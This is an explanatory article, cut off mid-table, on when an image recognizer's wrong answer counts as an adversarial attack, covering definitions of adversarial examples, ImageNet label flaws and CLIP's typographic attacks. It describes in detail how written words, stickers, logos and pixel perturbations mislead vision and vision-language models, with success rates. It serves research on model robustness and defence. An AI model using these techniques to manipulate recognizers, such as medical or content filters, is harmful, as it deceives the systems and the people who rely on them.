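# Misclassification or attack: when an image recognizer's unexpected answer counts as an adversarial failure

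## How an image recognizer answers, and five tests for an attack

An image recognizer is a program that takes a picture and returns one or more words for what the picture shows. Image recognizers sort holiday photographs, read road signs for cars and look for banned images on social media. Some of their mistakes are ordinary, and others happen because somebody prepared a picture to cause them. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. The line between the two kinds of mistake has been disputed roughly since the term appeared in 2013, and it is hardest to draw when the unexpected answer names something that is in the picture.

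*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), the written version of a lecture on the security of machine learning, describes a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag. Ian Goodfellow, then a researcher at Google, took the picture with his phone and gave it to a state-of-the-art vision model, which returned one tag, "material". His family weren't certain what the object was either, but they could tell it was fruit, and apple was their top guess. When he blurred the picture, the model correctly tagged it "still life photography", so it could recognize pictures of this general kind. Goodfellow thought the bag was too distracting. He counts the photograph as an adversarial example because he had gone looking for a strange setting that would fool the model.

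Someone else might reply that a mesh bag is made of material, and that nobody told the model to look past the bag. Was the model fooled, or did it give a fair answer to a vague request?

### Scores, probabilities and a forced choice

The simplest kind of recognizer is a classifier, a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. The list is its label set. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write a classifier as a function f from m numbers, the pixel values of the image, to one of the labels 1 to k. In between, a neural network (a long chain of arithmetic whose settings come from training on labelled pictures) computes a raw score for each label. A last step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores are s₁ to sₖ, the probability of label i is

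exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₖ)).

A classifier with the labels "apple", "bag" and "orange" might give a photograph of an apple in a bag the scores 3.0, 2.8 and 0.5 (the numbers are invented). The exponentials are 20.09, 16.44 and 1.65, which add up to 38.18, so the probabilities are 52.6%, 43.1% and 4.3%. The classifier returns only the top label, "apple", and doesn't show the 43.1% for "bag". If some change to the picture raises the score for "bag" from 2.8 to 3.1 and leaves the other scores alone, the probabilities become 45.7%, 50.5% and 3.8%, and the answer changes to "bag", even though both objects were in the picture before and after the change.

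Softmax compares the scores only with one another, so a picture that fits none of the labels can still get a high probability for one of them. A photograph of a tiger might get scores of −3, −5 and −6, which softmax would turn into a probability of 84.4% for "apple". That figure means only that "apple" scored higher than "bag" and "orange", and is no evidence that the picture shows an apple. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), which proposes a defence against adversarial examples, describes a classifier for handwritten digits that receives an image with no digit in it. The classifier cannot reject the image and is "forced to output a class label".

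Goodfellow's model returned tags rather than a single label, and many newer models take a written question along with the picture and reply in words. These systems don't have to give exactly one answer from the list, but they still have to select which of several true things to mention.

### What a wrong answer presupposes

Marking "bag" as an error requires three things. The first is an intended question, which is what the user or designer wants to know about the image, whether or not the system was told. The second is a label set that contains an answer to that question. The third is an answer key, often called ground truth, which is the set of labels used to mark answers right or wrong. These three often don't match in ImageNet-1k, the collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used for over a decade to compare classifiers.

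*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes how ImageNet's builders chose pictures for its thousand classes. They collected images from the web and gave each a provisional label based on the accompanying text or category. Paid crowd workers then confirmed whether an object with that label was present, without being offered alternative labels. The label "computer mouse" therefore means only that a worker confirmed there was a computer mouse somewhere in the photograph. One photograph with that label also shows objects from at least eleven other ImageNet classes, including a monitor, a desk and a printer, but the usual scoring counts any of those answers as wrong.

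The label set also has problems. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, though people now use the two words for the same thing. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions, on the training images labelled "laptop", it chose "laptop" for 35.8% of them and "notebook" for 44.6%. The class "sunglass" contains sunglasses, which also have their own class, although by its dictionary definition it should contain lenses for starting fires. A car wheel can exist without a car, but a photograph of a sports car rarely has no wheels in it, so it is unclear which label should count as correct.

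In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, the newest count of errors in the answer key, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the part of ImageNet-1k that researchers use for testing. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. They also found that 33.3% of the images fit several labels and 3.8% contain nothing on the list of labels, so a classifier confined to that list cannot be right about the latter group. Where several labels fit, the search query that found the image had typically determined which one went into the key.

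Their own relabelling had the same kind of problem. They first asked annotators to mark every visible object, but the results depended on how hard each annotator looked, so they switched to objects that stand out on first viewing. They also had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun. An earlier trial used difficult images on which the AI model GPT-4o and the annotators gave different answers. About half the time, the annotators switched to the model's answer or added it to their own.

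The question "What is in this picture?" is underspecified when asked about a photograph of a cluttered desk, because more than one answer fits, even if the user has a definite intention. For a plain classifier, the label set and training data take the place of a question in words. The intended question is even harder to determine for general-purpose models, because their makers did not design them for any single well-defined task, as *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) points out for language models.

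All three can be specified in advance. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which a program must say whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle, or abstain. Attackers could submit any image, altered or not. An attack would count only if a panel of human judges agreed unanimously that the image was unambiguously one of the two and the program confidently named the other. To stop programs from winning by abstaining, the rules required them to answer correctly on 80% of a set of ordinary pictures. Such a contest leaves little room for disputes about the fair answer because the organisers exclude every picture that could start one, which would rule out most of the pictures disputed elsewhere.

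### Four definitions of an adversarial example

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term for something quite narrow. Start with an image x that the classifier gets right, pick a wrong label l, and search for the smallest change r that produces it:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r staying in its allowed range.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The altered images looked the same as the originals to people, but the classifier misclassified them. An attacker's change to an image is called a perturbation, and in this definition it has to be imperceptible.

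A small change also lets the altered picture keep the original's correct label without anyone having to check it, because a change too small to see cannot turn a bus into an ostrich. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) states this explicitly as an assumption.

With larger changes the assumption can fail, and the choice of what to compare the new answer with then matters. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that some researchers compare the classifier's answer on the altered image with its answer on the original ("prediction change"), some with the true label of the original ("corrupted instance"), and some with the true label of the altered image ("error region"). Suppose someone adds a pen stroke to a handwritten 1 so that everybody now reads it as a 7, and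 a perfect reader answers "7". That reader has fallen for an adversarial example by the first two standards, but is right by the error-region standard, which Diochnos and colleagues recommend. The three standards agree whenever the classifier was right about the original and the change doesn't alter the true label. Adding an object to the scene, or sticking a written note to one already there, does change what the image shows. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) still presents all three standards.

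The small-change definition is still the common one. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) describes it as often the most intuitive and widely accepted definition, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from it without discussion.

Meng and Chen define an adversarial example by the origin of the picture rather than the size of the change. The classifier's answer must differ from the prevailing human judgment, and the picture must not be one that occurs naturally for the task. Every classifier gets some natural pictures wrong, they argue, and people have always called those mistakes testing errors, a sign that the classifier generalizes poorly. The second condition is meant to include only pictures that an attacker has made artificially. An adversarial image that someone prints out and photographs again still counts, because the process that normally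 supplies pictures for the task did not produce it. It is hard to say whether Goodfellow's apple meets the second condition, because he staged the scene but the picture is an undoctored photograph of groceries.

The broad definition comes from a blog post of the same year, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which Goodfellow wrote with five colleagues. It defines adversarial examples as inputs "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Goodfellow, who says he coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, explained in his 2018 lecture what this definition implies. The picture need not be a slightly altered copy of anything. The standard is correct behaviour in some absolute sense. Human labels may be the best approximation available, but people fall for optical illusions too, and a machine might one day be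 harder to fool than they are. An input also counts as adversarial even if it fails to fool the model. If only successful attempts counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could use it to compare defences.

In support of the absolute standard, Elsayed and colleagues, including Goodfellow, add that if an error just meant a departure from human judgment, nothing could be an adversarial example for a human. They concede that the standard is harder to apply to pictures than to a question with an objective answer, such as whether a number is prime, because they consider it philosophically difficult to define the "real" class of an image that no camera could have taken.

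Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a review of what attackers need to know, define an adversarial example as an input that someone crafted specifically to trigger an incorrect answer. Unlike Goodfellow, they require it to succeed. They call it "grounded" if its maker started from a harmless sample. They don't limit how far the input can be from that sample, so a school bus with a large sticker across it could be grounded. A picture drawn from scratch could not, because it has no starting sample.

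### What real attackers are free to do

The most thorough criticism of the small-change definition came from within the field, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). The paper takes the broad definition literally, so what matters about an adversarial example is that an adversary supplied it. It then examines what adversaries of real systems can do, and distinguishes five degrees of freedom.

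| Freedom | What the attacker may supply | Real or plausible case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given picture, with changes that no human can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given picture with any visible change, as long as the content survives | Pirates crop or re-film a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A banned visitor walks past a face-recognition camera in disguise while guards look on |
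| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain message or function | Spammers put their advertisement into an image |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

The empty case in the first row is central to the paper. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. Attackers may well prefer to be discreet, but if a discreet change does not work, they can make a cruder one or start from a different picture, and pirates, for example, don't care whether viewers notice the cropping, because the viewers are on their side.

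Yet well over fifty papers on defences, by their count, had followed what they call the standard rules. Under these rules, the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may alter it by at most a fixed amount ε. Researchers measure the change with a formula such as Szegedy's, which is a poor guide to how different two pictures look to a person. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel, for example, is hardly visible but counts as a large change.

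The paper examines the scenarios that researchers had used to motivate these rules. A vandal who wants to confuse self-driving cars could compute a subtle pattern for a stop sign, but could also cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras would do better with a spray that overexposes the number plate than with a subtly altered plate, because the spray also stops the human checking the photographs from reading the plate. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, had done roughly this for fun, with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

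Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the best defence then known under the standard rules, a classifier for handwritten digits that had withstood many attempts to break it. When they left each digit legible but changed the background pixels without limit, the classifier misclassified every altered image. Even drawing a plain line across the image at a random angle caused a misclassification, after a median of six tries.

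Goodfellow, a co-author of the critique, also defended research on small changes. In his lecture he called the small-change game a toy and compared it to the fruit fly in biology: clear, difficult and good for basic research, but not meant to model practical security. The game is also very convenient, because no human has to label the attacker's pictures. That seems a fair defence of the game as a research tool, but it gives no reason to define "attack" by the game's rules. Six years later, Fenaux and Kerschbaum judged that the criticism still partly held, although attack research had moved on to some of the freer categories.

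Not every error comes from an attack, and the knocked-over stop sign shows that an attack can also succeed without causing an error. The vandal gets what he wants, but the recognizer may have made no mistake, since there is no longer an upright sign for it to find.

### Five tests

The definitions depend on different features of a case. Separating these features gives five tests, each of which can be applied to a single picture.

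*Intent.* Under this test, an input is an attack if someone designed it to get a wrong answer. This is the broad definition, and it is still in use. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on systems that predict how a scene will develop, treats unusual inputs as non-adversarial when they arise from the environment rather than from deliberate manipulation. The mesh bag counts as an attack by Goodfellow's own account. A shopper who took the identical photograph by accident would have produced an ordinary error, so applying the test requires knowing how a picture came about as well as its pixels. The test is less clear for a test set attack, in which somebody chooses the picture with bad intent but designs nothing.

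*Small change.* Is the input close to one that the system handles correctly? This test requires an original input, a measure of distance and a limit on that distance. The mesh bag example has no original. The natural candidate would be the same apple without the bag, but Goodfellow does not report trying it.

*Human agreement.* Would people, asked the same thing, call the answer wrong? *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) builds a definition around this test for attacks that may change colours and textures freely. The most common human label must be the same before and after the change, the model's answer must differ from it, and people must not rate the altered picture as noticeably more doctored than the original. It matters a good deal that people are asked the same thing. Goodfellow's family said "fruit" when trying to name the object, but nobody asked them whether "material"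 was a false tag.

*Stated question.* Is the answer wrong for the question the system was actually asked? Fazlija and colleagues come close to this test when they exclude pictures with more than one correct label, because an attacker could otherwise "falsely claim" success by pushing the model from one valid label to another. Accepting every valid label can noticeably change measured accuracy. When Volkov and colleagues scored the same models on ImageNet with their new key, which accepts any label that fits, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for conventionally trained classifiers and by 5–6% for multimodal language models. For a classifier, one has to infer the question from the label set and the training data, and the data may fit several questions equally well. "Material" is a good answer if the system was asked for any true tag, but a bad one if it was asked for the main object.

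*Re-asking.* Does a clearer question bring the right answer? Finding out takes an experiment. If a model that first said "material" replies "an apple" when someone asks what is inside the bag, it could recognize the apple all along and the first request was too loose. If it still says "material", a loose request does not explain the failure. Goodfellow's blurring does not test this, because he changed the picture and kept the request. The clearer question must not give the answer away, as "which fruit is in the bag?" would by ruling out most of the alternatives. The system must also be able to take a new question. A classifier with a fixed label set cannot, but a model that accepts its labels as written text can. In 2021, researchers showed a model of this kind the apple they had labelled "iPod".

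## The apple labelled "iPod"

In March 2021, two months after OpenAI announced its CLIP model, researchers at the company wrote "iPod" on a piece of paper and stuck it to a Granny Smith apple. CLIP classified the bare apple correctly, but with the paper attached, it classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. OpenAI called this an attack. Within days, others argued that it hardly counted as one, because of the kind of question CLIP had to answer.

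### Captions in place of a label set

CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on images and captions from the internet, without giving them a list of labels to learn. The training pushed each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

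A user who wants a classifier supplies the labels afterwards, written out as text. This is called zero-shot classification, because the model classifies without any training on those labels. Stanislav Fort, in *Pixels still beat text*, a blog post of March 2021, breaks it into four steps:

1. Encode the image as a vector v.
2. Encode a text description of each possible class, such as "cat" or "bird", as a vector t.
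3. Compare v with each t.
4. Return the class whose description matches best.

The comparison in step 3 is a cosine similarity:

similarity(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

Here v · t means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and ‖v‖ and ‖t‖ are the lengths of the vectors. The similarity lies between −1 and 1, and is higher when the vectors point in more similar directions. Multiplying the similarities by a constant and applying softmax gives probabilities, as with other classifiers.

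So the captions are both the label set and the only place where users can say what they want to know. Their wording matters even when nobody has tampered with the picture. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) reports a test of a small version of CLIP on ImageNet's thousand classes. The model got 56.7% of the pictures right with untuned captions and 63.4% with captions that people had tuned, a practice called prompt engineering.

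### One neuron for a thing and its name

The labelled apple was a by-product of research into what individual neurons in CLIP's image network respond to, which Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) published as *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. A neuron here is one of the many numbers the network computes from a picture, and it "fires" when its value is high. One neuron fired for photographs of a person in a Spider-Man costume, comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, spiders, and a picture of the written word "spider". The closest match they found in an older image classifier was a neuron that fired for human faces but not for drawings of faces or for text.

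Neurons like this let a written word decide the answer. Once the caption is fixed, Goh and colleagues show, CLIP's score for an image is roughly a weighted sum over the neurons near the end of the image network:

score ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Each a is how strongly a neuron fires for the image, and each w is a weight that depends on the caption. Suppose a neuron has a large weight for the caption "iPod" and fires both for the device and for its written name. It then adds the same amount to the score whichever one triggers it. Even if the neurons that respond to apples fire as before, the recognizer picks "iPod" if that caption has the higher score.

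Single neurons can matter a lot in such a sum. The researchers built an ImageNet classifier that used only about three of CLIP's neurons per class, and the right class was still among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time.

OpenAI trained CLIP only to match pictures with captions, but it also learned to read. Materzyńska and colleagues suspect that this happened because products, signs and shopfronts in the training pictures often have their names written on them, which makes the writing a good guide to the caption. A picture of a chocolate bar that says "Snickers", for example, probably has a caption that says "Snickers" too. The ability to read seems to develop late. In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) followed models of this type through training and found that they gradually came to recognize the general content of pictures from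 early on, but the ability to read text appeared abruptly after a long stretch of training.

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. When CLIP turned out to be using text to classify images, he suggested attacking it with text, and his co-author Chelsea Voss ran the tests.

### Eight copies of one word

A few household objects with handwritten labels don't show how often the trick works, so Goh and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They printed a word eight times on each photograph, always in the same places and the same style of type. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the top answer to the class they were aiming for.

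For one photograph of a chihuahua, the classifier originally gave "chihuahua" 17.5%, just ahead of "miniature pinscher" at 14.3%. With "pizza" printed on the picture eight times, it gave "pizza" 83.7% and "chihuahua" 1.5%. For a photograph of a meerkat covered in the word "iPod", it gave "iPod" 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

The researchers found their words in two ways. They searched the list of class names for short ones that worked, which turned up "pizza", "rifle", "radio" and "shark" among others. They also looked for neurons that were sensitive to particular bits of text, which gave them words that aren't class names at all. Their results for four target classes show how much the success rate varied:

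| Target class | Text on the picture | Share of pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" reports a best success rate of 97% and describes it as competitive with an earlier printed sticker that made classifiers answer "toaster". These are poor adversarial examples by the small-change definition, since anyone can see the words. Some of the pictures would also fail Szegedy's requirement that the classifier start out right. The classifier got only 74.2% of the unaltered photographs right, and the success rate is a share of all the photographs, including those it got wrong.

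The table makes it hard to defend the model's answers as fair. "iPod" is at least written on the apple, so it is a sort of answer to "what does this picture say?" But a photograph of a dog with dollar signs on it contains neither a piggy bank nor those words, and it would be hard to find a reading of the question that makes "piggy bank" right. The neuron that fires for piggy banks also fires for "$$$", "price" and "cheap", so the classifier got from the dollar signs to "piggy bank" by association.

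The researchers took these measurements with a linear probe rather than with captions. The probe is a simple classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, with CLIP's neurons as its input. Someone who trains a classifier on labelled pictures of chihuahuas has specified the intended question about as well as people usually do, yet the text still determined the answer. But ImageNet presumably contains very few dogs with "pizza" written across them. A probe that relies on the animal and one that relies partly on written names would do about equally well on ImageNet's pictures, so the training didn't determine which would result.

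Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, tested many more variations by hand and summed up CLIP's behavior as "read first, look later". CLIP classified an apple with the word "bee" on it as a bee with more than 98% confidence. Larger writing had more effect. A small "bike" on a photograph of a Model T Ford lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer, but a large "mountain bike" or "oxcart" changed the answer. On an empty crossword grid, the words "meat loaf" easily determined CLIP's answer, but when other words filled the background, they had to be in much larger type to do so.

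The researchers also give examples where CLIP responded to an image's appearance rather than its text. When they wrote "alphabet" in letters made of spider webs, CLIP answered "spider web". These are single pictures they made themselves, so they show what can happen but not how often.

Goh and colleagues compare this to the Stroop effect in people. When the name of one colour is printed in ink of another, such as "green" in red ink, people name the ink colour more slowly and make more mistakes than when the two match. CLIP had a very high error rate when the researchers had it classify such pictures by colour. They point out that CLIP, unlike people, cannot slow down for harder cases. The comparison is also useful for the human-agreement test, because the written word interferes with people's answers too, but they mostly answer correctly because someone has told them that the question is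 about the ink.

### Four opinions in March 2021

OpenAI considered these to be attacks and named them "typographic attacks". In its announcement, it says that they fool the model into absurd classifications, that photographs of handwriting are often enough, and that the method works "in the wild" with only pen and paper. It attributes the problem to what it calls fallacies of abstraction, in which CLIP's neurons generalize so broadly that they respond alike to an object and a symbol for it. In their paper, Goh and colleagues add that the attacks work only on models with such neurons, but that even a six-year-old could carry one out against those models. These attacks fit the broad definition of an adversarial example.

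Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, found the result interesting but disliked the description because it made CLIP sound stupid. As he saw it, CLIP had to complete a caption like "an image of ___" using only the names of ImageNet classes. He wrote that CLIP quite possibly "knows" that the picture shows an apple with a piece of paper saying "iPod", but had no way to give that answer. He had no experiment to support this at that point, but he warned against saying that CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod.

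The writer Gwern Branwen replied that other people had already done the experiment. He thought these were attacks only on the most generous interpretation, since CLIP can tell the difference, and he considered its ability to read a strength. He also pointed out that class names are often ambiguous without context. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and one collection of pet photographs has a class called "boxer", which could also mean an athlete.

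Fort asked whether the labelled objects were adversarial examples and concluded that people should not view them as a traditional adversarial attack. He based this mostly on a comparison with a traditional attack. He used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. He wrote the class names on paper by hand and pasted pictures of these stickers onto the photographs.

CLIP classified 87.37% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly without stickers, and all 10,000 correctly when each had a sticker naming its true class. The mechanism that corrected these mistakes is the same one that made the model label the apple an iPod. Whether the influence of text counts as a fault therefore depends on whether the text is true.

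Next, Fort tried to override the effect of the stickers. He took a picture that CLIP classified correctly, added a sticker that changed the answer to a second class, and then computed a tiny pixel change that switched it to a third. This typically took fewer than 100 rounds of adjustment, and the result was very hard to distinguish from the stickered picture. He could also alternate stickers and pixel changes, and the answer followed the most recent one. For example, a "truck" sticker made CLIP classify a cat as mostly a truck, a pixel change made the answer a dog, and another "truck" sticker changed it back to a truck.

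When he allowed changes only outside the sticker, the attack worked nearly as well; in one example, confidence was 96% instead of 98%. When he allowed changes only inside the sticker, it often failed, perhaps because the sticker was so small.

Unlike the tiny pixel change, a sticker adds something to the scene that a longer caption could mention, a difference Fort doesn't spell out. A person couldn't describe what the pixel change adds, so no better caption would have made "dog" a reasonable reply.

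### Changing the captions

Branwen based his claim that CLIP "does know the difference" on a short video by Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine-learning research, and a Twitter thread it inspired. Kilcher's "super easy fix" was to rewrite the captions without changing the picture or the model. The thread, from 7 March, explained the errors partly by the use–mention distinction, the difference between using a word to refer to a thing and mentioning the word itself. A picture of the word "iPod" mentions iPods without containing one. CLIP gave better answers when the captions made this explicit, at least on the handful of pictures the thread's author had tried. After seeing this, Shah told his readers that better captions significantly reduced the errors, and that CLIP did "know" it was looking at an apple with paper on it.

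Suppose a user gives CLIP three captions for the labelled apple and later adds a fourth. The similarities in this example are invented, and CLIP multiplies them by 100 before applying softmax.

| Caption | Similarity | Probability with three captions | Probability with four |
|---|---|---|---|
| an apple | 0.25 | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| an iPod | 0.29 | 98.2% | 4.7% |
| a library | 0.17 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| an apple with a note saying iPod | 0.32 | not offered | 95.2% |

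With three captions, "an iPod" scores 98.2%. When a fourth caption describes the picture accurately, "an iPod" drops to 4.7% and the accurate caption scores highest, though the picture, the model and the first three similarities are unchanged. Like the tiger's 84.4% for "apple", the 98.2% meant only that "an iPod" matched the picture better than two rather poor alternatives.

This is a good argument against reading too much into the first answer, and it supports Shah's warning. But the argument has limits, because although the new caption gives the user a better answer to look at, "an iPod" is still about 55 times as probable as "an apple", exactly as before.

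The fourth caption's wording might also give the answer away, since it is the only caption that mentions a note and the only one that contains both "apple" and "iPod". Either feature could give it the highest score, even if CLIP couldn't tell which was the fruit and which was the writing. A fairer test would include "a pear with a note saying iPod" and "an iPod with a note saying apple". If the right caption still scored highest, that would be much stronger evidence that CLIP can tell the object from its label.

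The demonstrations were small. The Twitter thread's author admitted, with some embarrassment, that the new captions didn't work for every example in OpenAI's post, and wondered whether they worked only for paintings, texts and symbols. The author guessed that larger versions of CLIP and better captions would fix the remaining failures.

A more practical objection is that the user has to know about the note. Someone who sorts a million photographs of fruit can't write a caption for every word that a prankster might stick on an apple. A program could first read the text in each picture and add it to the captions, but graphics can mislead a model too. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a search for any text or graphic that shifts a model's answer, including logos and words that don't match the target class. Some combinations succeeded 100% of the time, and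 attacks found on one model worked on others up to 90% of the time.

The researchers also tried the caption remedy, with descriptions such as "an image of an adult person with the word 'Senton' on the top left". Graphics proved harder than text, and they needed a second model to describe the logo. Few users would guess in advance that the word "Senton" might affect how a model classifies people.

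Testing the image again with different captions can show that an error came partly from a poor choice of captions, but the user may not be to blame for that choice, and someone may still have attacked the system. A person who attaches the note because the user's captions don't allow for it is exploiting a weakness, even if other captions would have produced the right answer.

### What CLIP represents, and what decides its answer

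Shah's "knows" could mean only that the information is somewhere in the model, or also that the model's answer depends on it. Later research has looked inside CLIP to find out how it handles objects and words.

Materzyńska and colleagues first checked whether CLIP connects written words with what they mean. They gave its image network pictures of plain text, such as the word "playground" on a white background, and tested whether it would match them with photographs of playgrounds. It chose the right word for 15.6% of photographs of places and 10.6% of ImageNet photographs. CLIP does far better with ordinary captions, but guessing would be right well under 1% of the time.

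Another test used 20,000 strings of random letters, which CLIP had most likely never seen in a photograph. CLIP had to match a picture of each string with the same string as text. It picked the right one out of 20,000 for 61.8% of the pictures, compared with 76.4% for real words. CLIP can evidently read letters even when they don't spell a word.

This suggested that spelling might be separable from visual content. The researchers trained a projection, a single matrix that maps CLIP's 512-number vectors to shorter ones, to keep the visual content and discard the spelling. They tested it on 180 photographs of 20 kinds of object carrying wrong labels. Ordinary CLIP named the object correctly in 49.4% of them, and CLIP with the projection did so in 77.2%. On normal ImageNet pictures, however, the projection lowered accuracy from 56.7% to 50.4%.

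The result supports Shah and Branwen in one respect. A matrix can only rearrange or drop what is already in the vector, so the vector must have contained enough information to identify many of the mislabelled objects. But the result also counts against them, because the user's captions were the same in both tests. Although the vector held that information and a caption named the object, CLIP still matched many of the pictures to the written word.

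Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced the processing of the writing to specific parts of the network. In the versions of CLIP they studied, the image network divides the picture into patches, and components called attention heads gather information from the patches into a summary that is updated at each layer. The researchers printed a wrong class name on each picture and trained two simple classifiers on the summary at every layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the written word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually, while accuracy for the word stayed low through the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half of the network and ended above 99%.

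Being able to extract information from a model doesn't prove that the model uses it, so the researchers also tried switching parts of the model off. A few heads in the later layers attended unusually strongly to the region with the text. They switched such heads off one at a time, keeping a head off only if that improved accuracy on the pictures with wrong words, and stopped before accuracy on normal pictures had dropped by 1%. In the end, they left at most about a tenth of the heads off.

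Accuracy on the mislabelled ImageNet pictures rose by up to 22 percentage points without retraining. On the photographs that Materzyńska and colleagues had collected, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 85.0%, but that of one of the larger models rose only from 50.6% to 60.6%. In a related experiment, the researchers reduced the heads' attention to the image without switching the heads off. For a picture of a firearm with the word "banana" on it, the probability of "firearm" rose from 3.2% to 75.4%.

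This is better evidence than a new caption because it shows what produced the wrong answer. The information about the object had reached the summary, but the text heads added something that outweighed it. "CLIP knows it's an apple" is a fair description of the information that reached the summary, but it leaves out the effect of the text heads, which is what matters to somebody relying on the answer.

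Hufe and colleagues also tested a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions. Adding text to the pictures lowered its accuracy at detecting melanoma by up to 22%, and switching off the text heads restored most of the lost accuracy. These errors are much harder to blame on a vague question, because the user wants to know whether a lesion is malignant, and writing "benign" next to a melanoma doesn't make that a fair answer.

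It is unclear how much CLIP relies on the meaning of a word and how much on the look of its letters. Noever and Noever found that writing "beetle" on an apple produced the answer "bee". The list of classes included "bee" but not "beetle" by itself. They took this as a near match, but the match could be in meaning, since both are insects, or in spelling, since "beetle" begins with "bee". In another of their tests, changing "Granny" to "Grannie" was enough to make CLIP go by the picture instead of the text, which suggests that the exact letters matter.

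Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, separated the two explanations with pairs of words. Some pairs meant the same but looked different, and others looked alike but differed in meaning. Across the network's layers, most of the improvement in telling meanings apart came from telling letter shapes apart. A clear separation by meaning appeared only in the final block. If so, saying that the model understood the label on the apple somewhat overstates what it did. Still, the answer comes from the final block, and something like meaning must affect it for the word "trash" to make the model classify a photograph as a waste container.

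Removing the text heads makes CLIP worse at reading, and Hufe and colleagues recommend their altered models only where manipulation is the greater worry. The fix may also fail in newer systems. It keeps text out of the summary that CLIP compares with captions, but many vision-language models, which take a written question along with the image, also use information from the individual patches. Writing in the image can therefore still affect the answer, even when the user asks explicitly about the object.

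## Misleading text when the question is explicit

If the recognizer got the labelled apple wrong only because the question was poorly posed, a clear question should produce the right answer. A researcher can test this by asking a vision-language model which object is in the picture, including that object among the possible answers, and checking whether a word written in the picture still changes the reply. It often does, although a single misleading word now has little effect on the strongest models.

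Some experiments resemble this check but don't include a plain question. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) adapts the Stroop test. It gives CLIP two descriptions of each picture, one of the written word and one of the colour, and records which matches better. For a red sign that says "EXIT", the word scored 0.99 and the colour 0.001. Models that answer in words, such as LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, also favoured the word. Both descriptions of the sign are true, so favouring the word would be an error only if the question were one that the written word answers wrongly.

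### A sticky note beside the object

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, put that kind of question to many models. They collected 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each with a handwritten sticky note next to it. The word on the note is unrelated to the object, so a clock might have a note with "taxi" written on it. The photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 different words. The researchers also made a copy of each photograph with the writing covered in the note's colour, to separate the effect of the word from the effect of the note itself.

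In the first test, 99 CLIP-type models chose between two captions for each picture, one naming the object and one naming the written word. On average, accuracy was 26 percentage points lower when the writing was visible. One of OpenAI's original CLIP models fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, well below the 50% that guessing would give.

Vision-language models were asked an explicit question, "What entity is depicted in the image?", and had to choose between two options, (a) and (b), such as "clock" and "taxi". A note that reads "taxi" does not depict a taxi, and the right answer was one of the two options, so the wrong one is hard to defend as a fair reply. Many models still gave it. The table lists model sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

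| Model | Correct, writing covered | Correct, writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% |
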